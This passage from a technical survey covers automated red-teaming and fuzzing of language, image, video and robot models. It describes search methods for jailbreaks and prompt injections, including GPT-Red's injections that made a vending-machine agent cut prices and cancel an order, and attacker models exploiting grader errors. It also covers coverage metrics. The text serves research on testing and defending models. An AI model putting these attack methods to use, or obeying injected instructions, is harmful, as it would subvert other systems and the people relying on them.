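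The starting population makes a large difference. *GPTFUZZER* tested 46 harmful questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat had refused to answer with any of the 77 human-written templates. Starting from the five best templates, the search succeeded on all 46 questions with an average of 22 queries. Starting from templates that had never worked on that model, it succeeded on only 21 within 500 queries per question.

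### Dividing tries between seeds

A tester with many seeds has to decide how many tries to spend on each. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payout rates. One of the selection rules in *GPTFUZZER* is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which picks the seed with the highest value of

r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

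Here r̄ is the seed's average reward, such as the share of its mutants that made the model fail. N is the total number of tries so far, n is the number of tries on this seed, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for seeds with few tries.

The table shows three seeds after 20 tries, with c at 0.5.

| Seed | Tries | Failures found | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
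| A | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The rule picks C, which has found nothing so far, because two tries are too few to dismiss it. If the next try on C also finds nothing, C's total drops to 0.62 and the rule picks A next. With c at 0.1, the bonuses would be smaller and the rule would have picked A immediately.

UCB needs only a verdict on each try, but a wrong verdict misdirects later tries. Suppose the judge mistakenly flags C's third mutant. C's total rises to 0.95, so C gets the next three turns even if none of them finds anything.

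A judge's false flags can add up quickly during a search. In a validation test, the judge that *GPTFUZZER* uses wrongly flagged 2.7% of acceptable replies, compared with 8.2% for GPT-4. At 2.7%, a search on a model that never fails would get its first false flag after about 37 tries on average. The rate must have been much lower in the search that started from unsuccessful templates, because 25 of the 46 questions went through 500 queries without a flag. A judge's error rate depends on the replies it sees, and a guided search can also lead to replies that the judge misreads more often than usual.

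### Searching through chains of changes

If one seed succeeds early, UCB can keep returning to it and its descendants while other seeds get little testing. To prevent this, *GPTFUZZER* arranges the prompts in a tree, with each mutant below its parent. The search starts at the top and uses the UCB formula to choose a branch at each level. It has a small chance of stopping partway down, so an older prompt can be mutated again. *GPTFUZZER* also reduces the reward for failures found deep in the tree, which makes the search less likely to keep following one long line of descendants.

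Software testers had already used tree search to select seeds, as *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes. They had a better signal because they could reward inputs that reached new parts of a program, whereas testers of a black-box chatbot can't see which parts of it a prompt exercises.

Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, use a tree to choose sequences of rewriting operators. Eight categories of operator and up to eight rewrites in a row give about 16.8 million full-length sequences, far too many to test. Their selection rule multiplies the bonus for each category by an advance estimate of how promising that category is. The estimate depends partly on the probability that the target model's reply will begin with a refusal, so the tester needs access to token probabilities.

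The beginning of a reply is weak evidence that an attempt succeeded, because a model can start politely and decline in the next sentence. Li and Song therefore use it only to guide the search, and have GPT-4 judge the full reply. When a sequence does well, its earlier steps share the credit, with less for steps further back. For the final results, they use a different model, GPT-4o, to determine which attempts succeeded. This makes it harder for the search to benefit from one judge's errors, although two models from the same company may make some of the same mistakes.

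### Keeping the best prompt of each kind

Quality-diversity search compares each mutant only with others of its kind, so a strong prompt of one kind can't replace a weaker one of another. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied this idea to test prompts. Its archive of prompts is a grid with one cell for each pairing of a risk category and a style. The system takes a prompt from the archive, picks a target cell, and has a language model rewrite the prompt to match that cell's category and style. The new prompt replaces the cell's current prompt only if a judge finds it more effective.

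An archive for the cooking assistant could have off-topic subjects as rows and styles as columns. The numbers below are the scores of the prompts currently in each cell.

| Subject | Slang | Misspelling | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 0.4 | 0.8 | empty |
| Tax | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A bicycle question in slang that scores 0.5 replaces the occupant of its cell, which scores 0.4. A misspelt bicycle question that scores 0.7 does not enter the archive because it fails to beat the occupant of its own cell, even though it beats the occupants of all the others. A role-play bicycle question that scores only 0.2 enters because its cell is empty, and one of its mutants may later score higher.

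In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) test each prompt and then sort it into one of 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. The safety classifier Llama Guard assigns the risk category and estimates the probability that a reply is unsafe, which serves as the score. A general-purpose language model identifies the style.

Their method therefore needs two classifications as well as a score, and all three can be wrong. If the style classifier makes mistakes, a full grid may contain fewer kinds of prompt than it appears to. If a harmless reply is mistakenly scored 0.99, a real failure that scores 0.95 can never replace it. Because each cell keeps the highest of many scores, the archive tends to collect overestimated scores. With only 154 cells, though, people can read every prompt and reply at the end.

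### Training a model to write the prompts

A tester can also train a language model to write test prompts. The target model replies to each prompt, and a judge scores the reply. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the prompt-writing model's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. This requires gradients only from the prompt-writing model, so the target can remain a black box.

Wang and colleagues describe the usual aim, which is to maximize the average of

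r(x, y) − λ ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and r is the judge's score. π(x) is the probability that the writer produces x, π₀(x) is the probability that a reference model would, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages prompts that the reference model would rarely produce, as the fluency penalty does in gradient-guided search.

For example, suppose λ is 0.1. A strange prompt scores 0.9, but the writer is 400 times as likely to produce it as the reference model is, so the penalty reduces its value to 0.30. An ordinary prompt scores 0.7, and the writer is three times as likely to produce it as the reference model is, so the penalty reduces its value only to 0.59.

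The reward can include other requirements. Wang and colleagues assign the writer a cell to aim for. They multiply the probability that the reply is unsafe by the probability that the reply fits the cell's category and the probability that the prompt fits its style. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. They train four writers and give each a share of the styles. Every 400 steps, they reassign the styles according to which ones each writer produces most.

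Li and Song also train a prompt writer, and reward it with the average of two scores from 1 to 10, one for harmfulness and one for consistency with the original request. With an average, a high score can make up for a low one. A mutant that has lost most of the request's meaning might score 10 for harmfulness and 2 for consistency, and it would get the same reward of 6 as a mutant that scores 6 for both. Multiplying the scores would instead give 20 and 36, favouring the mutant that stayed closer to the request.

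### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, a prompt writer that OpenAI announced in July 2026, was trained on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the training used computing power on the scale of some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which try to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. A direct injection is part of the user's message, such as a request that tries to persuade the cooking assistant to break its rule. An indirect injection is in material the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page.

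*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the writer is trained. In each round, the writer gets a scenario, a goal and one place where it can insert text. It can try drafts on the target model before submitting a final version. After each draft, it receives the target's reply, feedback from judges and often the token probabilities. In one exercise, it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

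The system then checks whether the submission follows the rules of the scenario. The submission earns a reward only if it follows them and achieves its goal. The target models train at the same time, and their reward depends on both resisting the injection and completing the original task, so a target can't do well by refusing everything. As the targets improve, old prompts stop working and the writer has to find new ones. The team used many targets because training against only one often narrowed the writer's tactics.

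A smaller part of the training covers harmful requests that the target should refuse. For these requests, the reward rises as the target's reply gets closer to a fully harmful answer. Two filters make it harder to earn the reward without finding a real failure. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

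The attacker models still found errors in the graders. In one test, the target was told never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its replies for them. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program treated the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a failure, though most people would probably see nothing wrong with the reply. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this one.

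OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a replica of a public contest whose scenarios were not in its training. GPT-Red made GPT-5.1 fail in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Training explains only part of this result. Wallace and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.5, the model they built GPT-Red from. It did about as well as the human testers when it had to write a single injection, and much better when it could try drafts on the target. They also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not.

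In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This rate measures resistance to a tester whose methods the model had trained on. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on indirect injections kept out of its training, including GPT-Red's strongest ones and some in entirely new settings. It resisted more than half of them, and 89% in the best case.

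### Mixing the families

A test system can also combine several kinds of mutation and use gradients only when they are available. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) built such a system to test whether a small change to a written command could make a robot do a different task, such as putting a bowl on a plate instead of on the stove.

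In each round, the system generates up to 512 mutants. Some contain typing errors, some change how words split into tokens, and some have a short phrase added at the end. Others are new mutations of the best prompts from earlier rounds, as in hill climbing. If the tester has access to gradients, the system also uses them to suggest which positions to change and what to put there. Because the gradients only add suggestions, the system works without them on a black-box model. Every mutant must pass the same filters, which allow at most 12 character edits and reject any mention of the other task, and it must still read as the original command.

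Running a robot takes time, so the system first scores the mutants on recorded camera images. For each image, it compares the movements the model produces for the mutant with those for the original command and for the other task. A mutant scores well if its movements are closer to those for the other task. This gives a detailed signal without gradients, but the recorded images become less relevant once the robot starts to move differently. The system therefore runs up to 16 mutants in full and adds the images from some of these runs to its collection.

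The system chooses which mutants to run by taking up to four from each of four ranked lists, because the 16 with the best scores might all contain the same kind of edit. Three of the lists use different measures of the robot's movements, and the fourth contains the best mutant from each family of operators. The fourth list gives weaker families a better chance of being chosen, but it has only four places for 12 families, so some can still be left out.

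On one robot model, random edits that passed the filters succeeded in 11.7% of cases, while the full system succeeded in 95.1%. Without images from new runs, the full system's rate was 79.3%. Puthumanaillam and colleagues did not test a version without gradient suggestions or one without balancing between families, so it is unclear how much either contributed. Their reported average of about 42 model queries per success is hard to reconcile with their counting method, which includes a query for every mutant on every image used to score it.

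## What do these methods find in image and video generators?

Image generators can fail more obviously than chatbots, because the picture may not show what the prompt describes. For example, a picture with no bicycle is a failure if the prompt was "A photo of a chef and a bicycle".

Most generators first pass the prompt through a text encoder, a language model that turns it into embeddings. A diffusion model then starts from a block of random numbers, called the initial noise, and removes a little of the noise at each of many steps. Every step also takes the embeddings as input, so the prompt influences both the outline and the details of the picture. A decoder converts the result into pixels. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, describe two other current designs. Hunyuan Image 3.0 produces a picture as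 a series of visual tokens, much as a language model writes text, and FLUX.2 takes a straighter path from noise to picture. They say counting remains hard because none of these designs explicitly represents a constraint such as "exactly four".

A tester can change the words, the embeddings or the initial noise. Changes to the words and embeddings work much as they do for language models. The initial noise is separate from the prompt, and the generator normally draws new noise for each picture, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time.

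### Losing the subject

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented a gradient-guided method called Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM). Each seed prompt names one of 1,000 kinds of object, either in a short phrase ("A photo of a…") or in a longer description written by GPT-4. ATM can replace or add words but must keep the object's name. It uses the Gumbel-softmax to follow the gradient from an image classifier back through the generator to the prompt. After 100 steps, it draws up to 100 mutants from the word probabilities it learned. A mutant succeeds if the classifier mislabels the resulting image.

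ATM succeeded on 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones, compared with 79.2% and 41.4% for random changes. Guidance seems to matter more for long prompts, but the comparison is uneven because the random mutants of long prompts stayed closer to their seeds. More search steps did not always help. On long prompts, the success rate was 68.7% after 50 steps, higher after 100, and 67.2% after 150.

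Du and colleagues identified four patterns among the failures:

- **Speed:** When "peafowl" replaced "peak" in a description of a mountain, the mountain disappeared. The subject whose outline forms faster tends to take over the picture.
- **Similar outlines:** "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather shaped like a salmon. A salmon and a magician, whose outlines differ, did not merge.
- **Double meanings:** Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" replaced the animal with a baseball bat.
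- **Word position:** In a description of clogs, replacing a word before "clogs" with another object's name made that object appear instead, but replacing a word after it did not.

The success rates probably overstate these weaknesses. One mutant includes "a sea lion and a spaniel", and a perfect picture of both would count as a failure if the classifier ranked the spaniel first. Other mutants no longer clearly describe the original object, such as one that turns a duck into a "duck shark". Removing the limits on meaning and fluency raised ATM's success rate on long prompts to 91.3%, but lowered the average similarity between mutant and seed from 0.84 to 0.37.

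### Searching the prompt and the noise

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAGE, which can search all three inputs. To search for a prompt, SAGE starts with a phrase such as "A photo of a cat" and has a language model suggest at least 100 next words. A gradient search then looks for an embedding that makes the cat disappear from the generated image, and SAGE adds the suggested word closest to that embedding. It repeats this to add up to ten words. The prompts remain readable because every added word comes from the language model.

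The team made 100 pictures from each prompt and counted a search as successful if more than 10% of those pictures failed. By human judgment, SAGE succeeded in 59.8% of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 6.4% for a simpler search that used the same language model.

Verbs caused some of the failures. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually worked, but 97% of the pictures for "a photo of a cat fighting fish" had no cat, probably because "fighting fish" is also the name of a kind of fish. "A cat chasing dogs" failed 66% of the time and "a cat playing with dogs" 29%.

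Changing the verb changes the request, but the picture should still contain a cat. This makes the test easier to validate than most chatbot tests, because the tester only has to check that the mutant still includes a cat, not that it means the same as its seed.

Liu and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DeepFloyd, which uses a large language model as its text encoder. The table shows the percentage of pictures that people judged failures for five kinds of difficult prompt.

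| Source of difficulty | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|
| Particular actions | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Linking verbs to nouns | 90.4% | 26.5% |
| Linking adjectives to nouns | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Keeping subject and object separate | 78.9% | 42.6% |
| Words with strong visual associations | 73.3% | 38.6% |

This suggests that many of the failures begin in the text encoder, although the two generators also differ in other ways. Actions improved least. DeepFloyd more often included the right objects but drew them distorted.

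Searching the initial noise is harder because the gradient fades as it passes back through all the denoising steps. SAGE adds a temporary shortcut that mixes the change being tested, d, directly into a later step:

z* = 0.9z + 0.1d

Here z is the partly denoised picture at that step. SAGE removes the shortcut before making the final picture. People confirmed that 80.7% of these searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 found real failures, compared with 12.5% for an ordinary gradient search. Some of the noise produced distorted pictures, and some produced a natural background without the requested object.

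Most of this noise could also occur in normal use. For five of the object types most prone to this problem, freshly drawn noise produced an unrelated picture 9.2% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even with the simplest prompt. At that rate, a tester who makes one picture from each of ten mutants has a 62% chance of seeing a failure even if the mutations have no effect. Testers therefore need to make as many pictures from the unaltered seed prompt as from its mutants. Du and colleagues give no failure rate for their unaltered prompts, so some of ATM's successes may be due to the noise rather than the mutations.

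*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the effect of chance by generating 25 pictures from each prompt and recording a failure only if fewer than 80% were correct. It combined 758 objects with up to two attributes each and found about 247,000 failing combinations on Stable Diffusion 1.5. To save time, it skipped combinations such as "jumping dog" if "dog" had already failed. Some of the failures may still be due to chance, since a prompt that produces a correct picture 85% of the time has a 16% chance of failing this test.

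### How testers judge a picture

A search that relies on an image classifier can fool the classifier instead of the generator, as happened with the safety classifier in GBRT. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by combining several classifiers, including one trained only on image edges. In a small test, adding the edge classifier raised the share of failures that people confirmed from 32.5% to 77.5%.

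Classifiers also miss failures. In the prompt searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE's classifiers flagged 45.4% of the pictures, while people judged 67.5% to be wrong. The classifiers mainly check whether the requested object, such as a cat, is present, so they can miss a picture in which the cat is doing the wrong thing.

Object detectors can count objects and compare their positions, but they need to recognize different names for the same thing. When *SANEval* (2026) removed the part of its system that handles synonyms, the average score for spatial relations fell from 0.40 to 0.10. If semantic substitution changes "couch" to "sofa" in a prompt, a detector that recognizes only one of the words may report the object missing even though it is in the picture.

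Another approach is to compare two pictures, as in metamorphic testing. *MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of prompts such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat", and used a detector to compare the objects in the two pictures. The detector reported a mismatch in 59% of pairs for Flux.dev and 71% for DALL-E 3. The usual errors were missing, duplicated or misplaced objects. In a sample of the reported mismatches, about 90% were genuine.

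A genuine mismatch isn't always a failure, however, because a prompt such as "There is a cat or a dog" has more than one correct picture. Shen and colleagues rewrote their "or" prompts for this reason, but some of their double negatives have the same problem. One of their counting templates, as printed, also pairs "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog", which call for different numbers of each animal. The figure for simpler prompts is easier to interpret. Flux.dev had mismatches in 21% of prompt pairs that used "and" without specifying positions. Different initial noise could account for some of these mismatches, so a tester should also compare pictures made from the same wording.

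Many recent studies judge outputs with a model that can read both text and images. This allows more detailed questions, but some qualities are still hard to assess. In *Imag-Eval* (2026), such models rarely agreed with people more than 70% of the time on whether a picture was cohesive.

### Content and motion in video

Video generators work similarly but denoise many frames together, so a video can fail in its motion as well as its content. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested four video models using only their outputs. It scored content by comparing embeddings of the video and the original prompt, and motion by using optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames. The seed prompts already scored well on all four models.

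The substitution method removes each word in turn to find the most important ones, then replaces up to three with synonyms. The insertion method tries 64 random words at the start of the prompt and keeps the one that lowers the score most. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, from separate searches for content and motion.

| Model | Content: original | Content: substitution | Content: insertion | Motion: original | Motion: substitution | Motion: insertion |
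|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 81.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 45.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| CogVideoX | 79.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 83.6 | 29.3 | 20.7 |
| Open-Sora | 80.1 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 67.9 | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 36.6 | 42.2 |

Neither method was consistently better for content. Insertion reduced motion more on every model except HunyuanVideo, which rewrites prompts before using them. Li and colleagues attribute the inserted words' weaker effect there to this rewriting. Testing a whole system can therefore give different results from testing the model alone.

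Tiny changes sometimes had large effects. In "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris", replacing "drinking" with "drink" made the panda disappear from CogVideoX's video. Other substitutions changed what the prompt asked for, such as replacing "panda" with "ailurus", the red panda's genus. The content score compares the video with the original prompt, so an accurate video of a red panda could lose points. Some motion mutants lost the verb endings that signal an action, as in "a kangaroo box with another kangaroo".

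Much of the effect of inserting a word came from trying many words, as in Best-of-N. On ModelScope, the best of eight words lowered the content score by 11.9 points and the best of 64 by 25.1. Some of this drop may come from ordinary variation between videos. A tester could measure that variation by making 64 videos from the unaltered prompt and taking the lowest score.

The number of tries also complicates comparisons between operators. Deleting the most important word lowered the score by 21.8 points, compared with only 2.4 for deleting the first word. Insertion lowered it by at least 20 points at every position tested, but there are thousands of words to insert at each position and only one way to delete a given word.

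Generating video is slow, so a tester might prefer to search for prompts that change the text embeddings and generate video only at the end. Li and colleagues tried this with a method designed for image generators, which adds five characters to the prompt. It lowered content scores by at most 3.3 points. On ModelScope, one version changed the embeddings slightly more than word insertion did, but the size of the change had almost no correlation with the loss of content, which makes it a poor risk score for these models.

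The motion score can also be misleading. On CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, some mutants lowered it by making the moving object smaller or the background calmer, even though the object kept moving. People would need to watch the videos to catch this, and even generating them can be slow. One HunyuanVideo clip at the highest quality can take 50 minutes, so 64 would take more than two days. The team used two-second clips at a lower resolution.

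### What still fails in newer generators

Recent studies of newer image generators mostly use fixed prompts, so they show which failures remain but not how many more a mutation search would find. Abdoli and colleagues tested four commercial systems on 48 difficult prompts based on descriptions of real photographs. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. Gemini and FLUX.2 lost points mainly for wrong counts and malformed shapes, while Ideogram and Hunyuan more often garbled text.

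One language model wrote a list of weighted criteria for each picture, and a second model applied it. The score is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the points available. For a picture of a car-shaped mailbox, FLUX.2 earned 44 of 54 points and lost 17 in penalties, scoring 27/54, or 50%. The second model accepted that the sign showed exactly the right address but also deducted six points for garbled characters on it. Without that deduction, the score would have been 61%. Errors of this size make the 2.5-point gap between the two leaders hard to interpret.

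Prompts with many objects remain difficult. Across six generators in *SANEval*, the average score for giving objects the right shape fell from 0.37 with one object to 0.13 with more than ten. For colour it fell from 0.62 to 0.41.

Rewording a prompt can help show whether a failure comes from the prompt or from the generator's limits. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026) diagnosed failures and rewrote the prompts to repair them. Missing objects made up 29.9% of the failures, wrong relations 27.1% and wrong attributes 23.0%. Missing objects were among the easiest to repair, and errors in rendered text were the hardest. Many of the remaining failures involved counting, rare poses or long text. In *AMVICC* (2026), rewording 40 prompts with added context did not improve DALL-E 3's accuracy.

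A chatbot should usually answer a misspelt question as if it were spelt correctly, but an image generator asked for a sign that reads "BICYLCE REPAIRS" should reproduce the misspelling. *Imag-Eval* reports that generators often deviate from such text, sometimes by adding a different spelling mistake from the one requested. A tester who adds random typos therefore has to treat words meant to appear in the picture separately from the rest of the prompt.

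## How is coverage measured?

Software testers usually measure coverage by how much of the code their tests run. If the tests run 150 of a program's 200 lines, the line coverage is 75%, and the tester can read the other 50 lines to see what the tests missed. Line coverage reveals almost nothing about a language model, because the program that runs the model executes nearly the same lines for every prompt. Testers also have no agreed unit for counting prompts. "How do I fix a bicycle puncture?" and "How do I mend a flat tyre?" could count as two prompts, as one request, or as a small part of one topic.

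A tester therefore has to choose what to count. Moshood and colleagues counted the safety claims in system cards, and quality-diversity search counts the cells of a grid. Other measures count neurons inside the model, differences between prompts, or techniques that made the model fail. Testers can also estimate how much their tests have not yet found.

### Counting neurons

Neuron coverage is the nearest equivalent of line coverage. Each neuron in a model produces a number, its activation. A set of tests covers a neuron if at least one test pushes its activation above a threshold t:

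neuron coverage = (neurons with an activation above t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

Suppose a model has four neurons and t is 0.5. If the puncture seed produces the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6), it covers the first and last neurons, so coverage is 50%. A mutant that produces (0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4) adds the second neuron and raises coverage to 75%. The calculation does not use the reply, so coverage rises whether the assistant refuses or answers the mutant.

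Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this measure and six variants on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Two of the variants count neurons whose activations go outside the range seen on the training data. The models had 110 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The team first checked whether coverage responds to errors or just to new text. They started with 5,000 texts a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered versions. The model still classified the altered versions correctly in one condition (noise) and misclassified them in the other (errors). In the paper's table, noise raised coverage by an average of 4.6 percentage points and errors raised it by 4.8. The paper gives the difference as 0.32% in its abstract and 0.28% beside the table, while the table's entries average about 0.23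 points. By any of these figures, almost all of the increase came from adding new text. Errors had a statistically significant extra effect for several of the variants, but it is too small to help a tester find them.

With the threshold t as low as 0.25, the original texts alone covered 100% of BERT's neurons, so no further test could raise the score.

Neuron coverage was better at detecting a lack of variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of original texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them, one the same size as the original set and one larger. On classification tasks, the three sets ranked in the expected order by coverage in 26 of 33 cases. At the highest threshold, the original texts covered 83.0% of BERT's neurons and the altered set of the same size covered 65.7%. A tester could therefore treat a low score as a warning that thousands of mutants come from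 too few seeds.

Coverage can also guide a search, as it does in American Fuzzy Lop. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 mutants from 1,000 seeds, using synonyms, tense changes and repetition. The guided versions of the search kept a mutant for further changes if it raised coverage. The table shows how many mutants changed the model's answer.

| What the search tried to increase | Mutants that changed the answer, out of 10,000 |
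|---|---|
| Nothing (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neurons above the threshold | 1,604 |
| Neurons above or below their training range | 1,815 |
| Neurons above their training range | 1,801 |
| Any of the three | 2,045 |

Using all three measures produced 456 more of these mutants than random mutation did, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but none of the paper's tables support that figure. Ordinary neuron coverage produced only 15 more than random mutation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

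Coverage may explain only part of the larger gain. The random version appears to have mutated only the original texts, while the guided versions could alter the same text several times, which gave them more chances to change the model's answer. A tester could separate the two effects by running a version that keeps just as many mutants but picks them at random. Some of the changes may also have altered the correct answer, as happened in the earlier tests with synonyms.

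### Comparing wording and meaning

A tester without white-box access can instead measure how much the prompts differ from one another. Self-BLEU, which *Texygen* (2018) introduced for comparing text generators, measures shared wording. It builds on BLEU, a score that shows how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in other texts. For single words and pairs of neighbouring words, the formula is

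BLEU = √(p₁p₂)

where p₁ is the share of the text's words that occur in the other texts and p₂ is the share of its word pairs that do. (The full formula also penalizes a text that is shorter than the ones it is compared with.) Self-BLEU scores each text in a set S against all the others and takes the average, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) explains:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σ BLEU(s, all other texts in S)

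A lower score means more varied wording. The table shows the score when a set contains the puncture seed and one other prompt.

| Second prompt | Self-BLEU of the pair |
|---|---|
| "How do I repair a bicycle puncture?" | 0.76 |
| "How do I file a tax return?" | 0.44 |
| "What's the best way to mend a flat bike tyre?" | 0 |

By this measure, the tyre question adds the most variety, although it has the same meaning as the seed. It appears to add more than the tax question, which tests a new subject. A tester who selects mutants for low Self-BLEU could therefore collect many rewordings of the puncture question and no questions about tax.

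The score also depends on the length of the word sequences. In *Texygen*'s comparison, one generator scored 0.950 with sequences of up to two words and 0.489 with sequences of up to five, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same maximum length.

Mean embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning:

d̄ = the average of 1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of prompts

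Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings of two whole prompts. If the pairwise distances between three prompts are 0.04, 0.30 and 0.35, the mean distance is 0.23.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, point out that surface changes, such as changes of case and irrelevant opening words, also inflate embedding distances. Adding "hOw do I fIx a bicycle puNcture?" to a set of prompts could therefore make the set look more varied without testing anything new. Prompt length can also affect the score. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the variety of a prompt writer's output fell during training, but the measured fall was smaller among prompts of similar length.

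An average can also hide repetition. Suppose a set of 100 prompts contains only two distinct prompts, each repeated 50 times, and these two have a cosine similarity of 0. The mean distance between pairs is about 0.51. A set of 100 different prompts that all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another has almost the same mean distance, 0.50.

The Vendi score separates these cases. It estimates the effective number of different prompts from the table of similarities between them:

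Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table after dividing every entry by the number of prompts. Each eigenvalue is the share of the set's variation along one independent direction. The first set has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and scores 2, while the second scores about 19. The Vendi score still relies on the embeddings, so it has the same difficulty with surface changes.

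### Counting techniques

Another approach is to sort the failures into categories and count how many categories contain at least one. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use six categories, including data leaks and misuse of tools. With k categories, coverage is

C = (1/k) Σ I(the highest score in category j > τⱼ)

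where τⱼ is the score at which a detector reports a failure in category j, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A hundred variants of one data leak give a coverage of 1/6, or 17%, while one failure in each category gives 100%. The formula therefore gives no credit for rewordings. However, a single false alarm can cover a category, and a full score doesn't show that the tester searched any category thoroughly.

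Damianakis and Psounis apply the same rule to smaller units, individual prompt injection techniques. They list 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques and grouped into six classes by how the writer constructs the injected text. Technique coverage is the share of the 34 techniques that succeeded at least once.

Their system, AutoPI, has a language model write an injection for every sub-technique and then revise the ones that fail. They compared it with several other systems, including Climbing the Hill (CtH), which learned to write injections through reinforcement learning, and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance. The main target was Qwen3.6-35B, working as an agent in 949 simulated scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. A second benchmark, IPI Arena, had 41 scenarios.

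| System | Success rate, AgentDojo | Techniques covered, all successes | Techniques in 98 successes | Techniques in 8 successes, IPI Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full list | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 | 8.8 |
| AutoPI, revising one fixed text | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 | 13.5 |

The success rates compare the systems using the same amount of computing for each. But the coverage figures for AgentDojo come from longer runs of PIMiner and CtH, which gave those two systems extra chances to find techniques.

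CtH succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI with the full list but covered ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of CtH's successes included a claim of authority. The choice of strategy seems to explain much of the difference in coverage, because AutoPI covered only 20 techniques when it kept revising one fixed text. The revised texts succeeded more often, but almost all of them kept a technique from the original.

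AutoPI writes its injections from the same list of techniques that defines the score, so its high coverage might be circular. To reduce this risk, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text three times, without knowing which system had written it or which technique was intended. A technique counted if it appeared in at least two of the three labellings. For successful texts from AutoPI's first pass through the list, the labels matched the intended technique 78% of the time, so they did not simply repeat AutoPI's instructions.

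A system with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so the team compared random samples of 98 successes from each system. AutoPI still led, but its lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

Embedding distance, which doesn't use the list, gave a less clear result. One embedding model put AutoPI slightly ahead of PIMiner (0.47 to 0.45), while another put PIMiner ahead. AutoPI led with both models when the team excluded the scenarios where the benchmark's own fixed text had worked. These checks suggest that AutoPI's variety is real but the 31 to 22 result exaggerates its advantage over PIMiner.

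On IPI Arena, the order reversed. Each system had few successes there, so the comparison used samples of eight. PIMiner's texts combined an average of 5.2 techniques, compared with 1.6 for AutoPI, so eight of them could show many more. If technique i appears in a share qᵢ of a system's successes, the expected number of techniques in k independent successes is

Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ]

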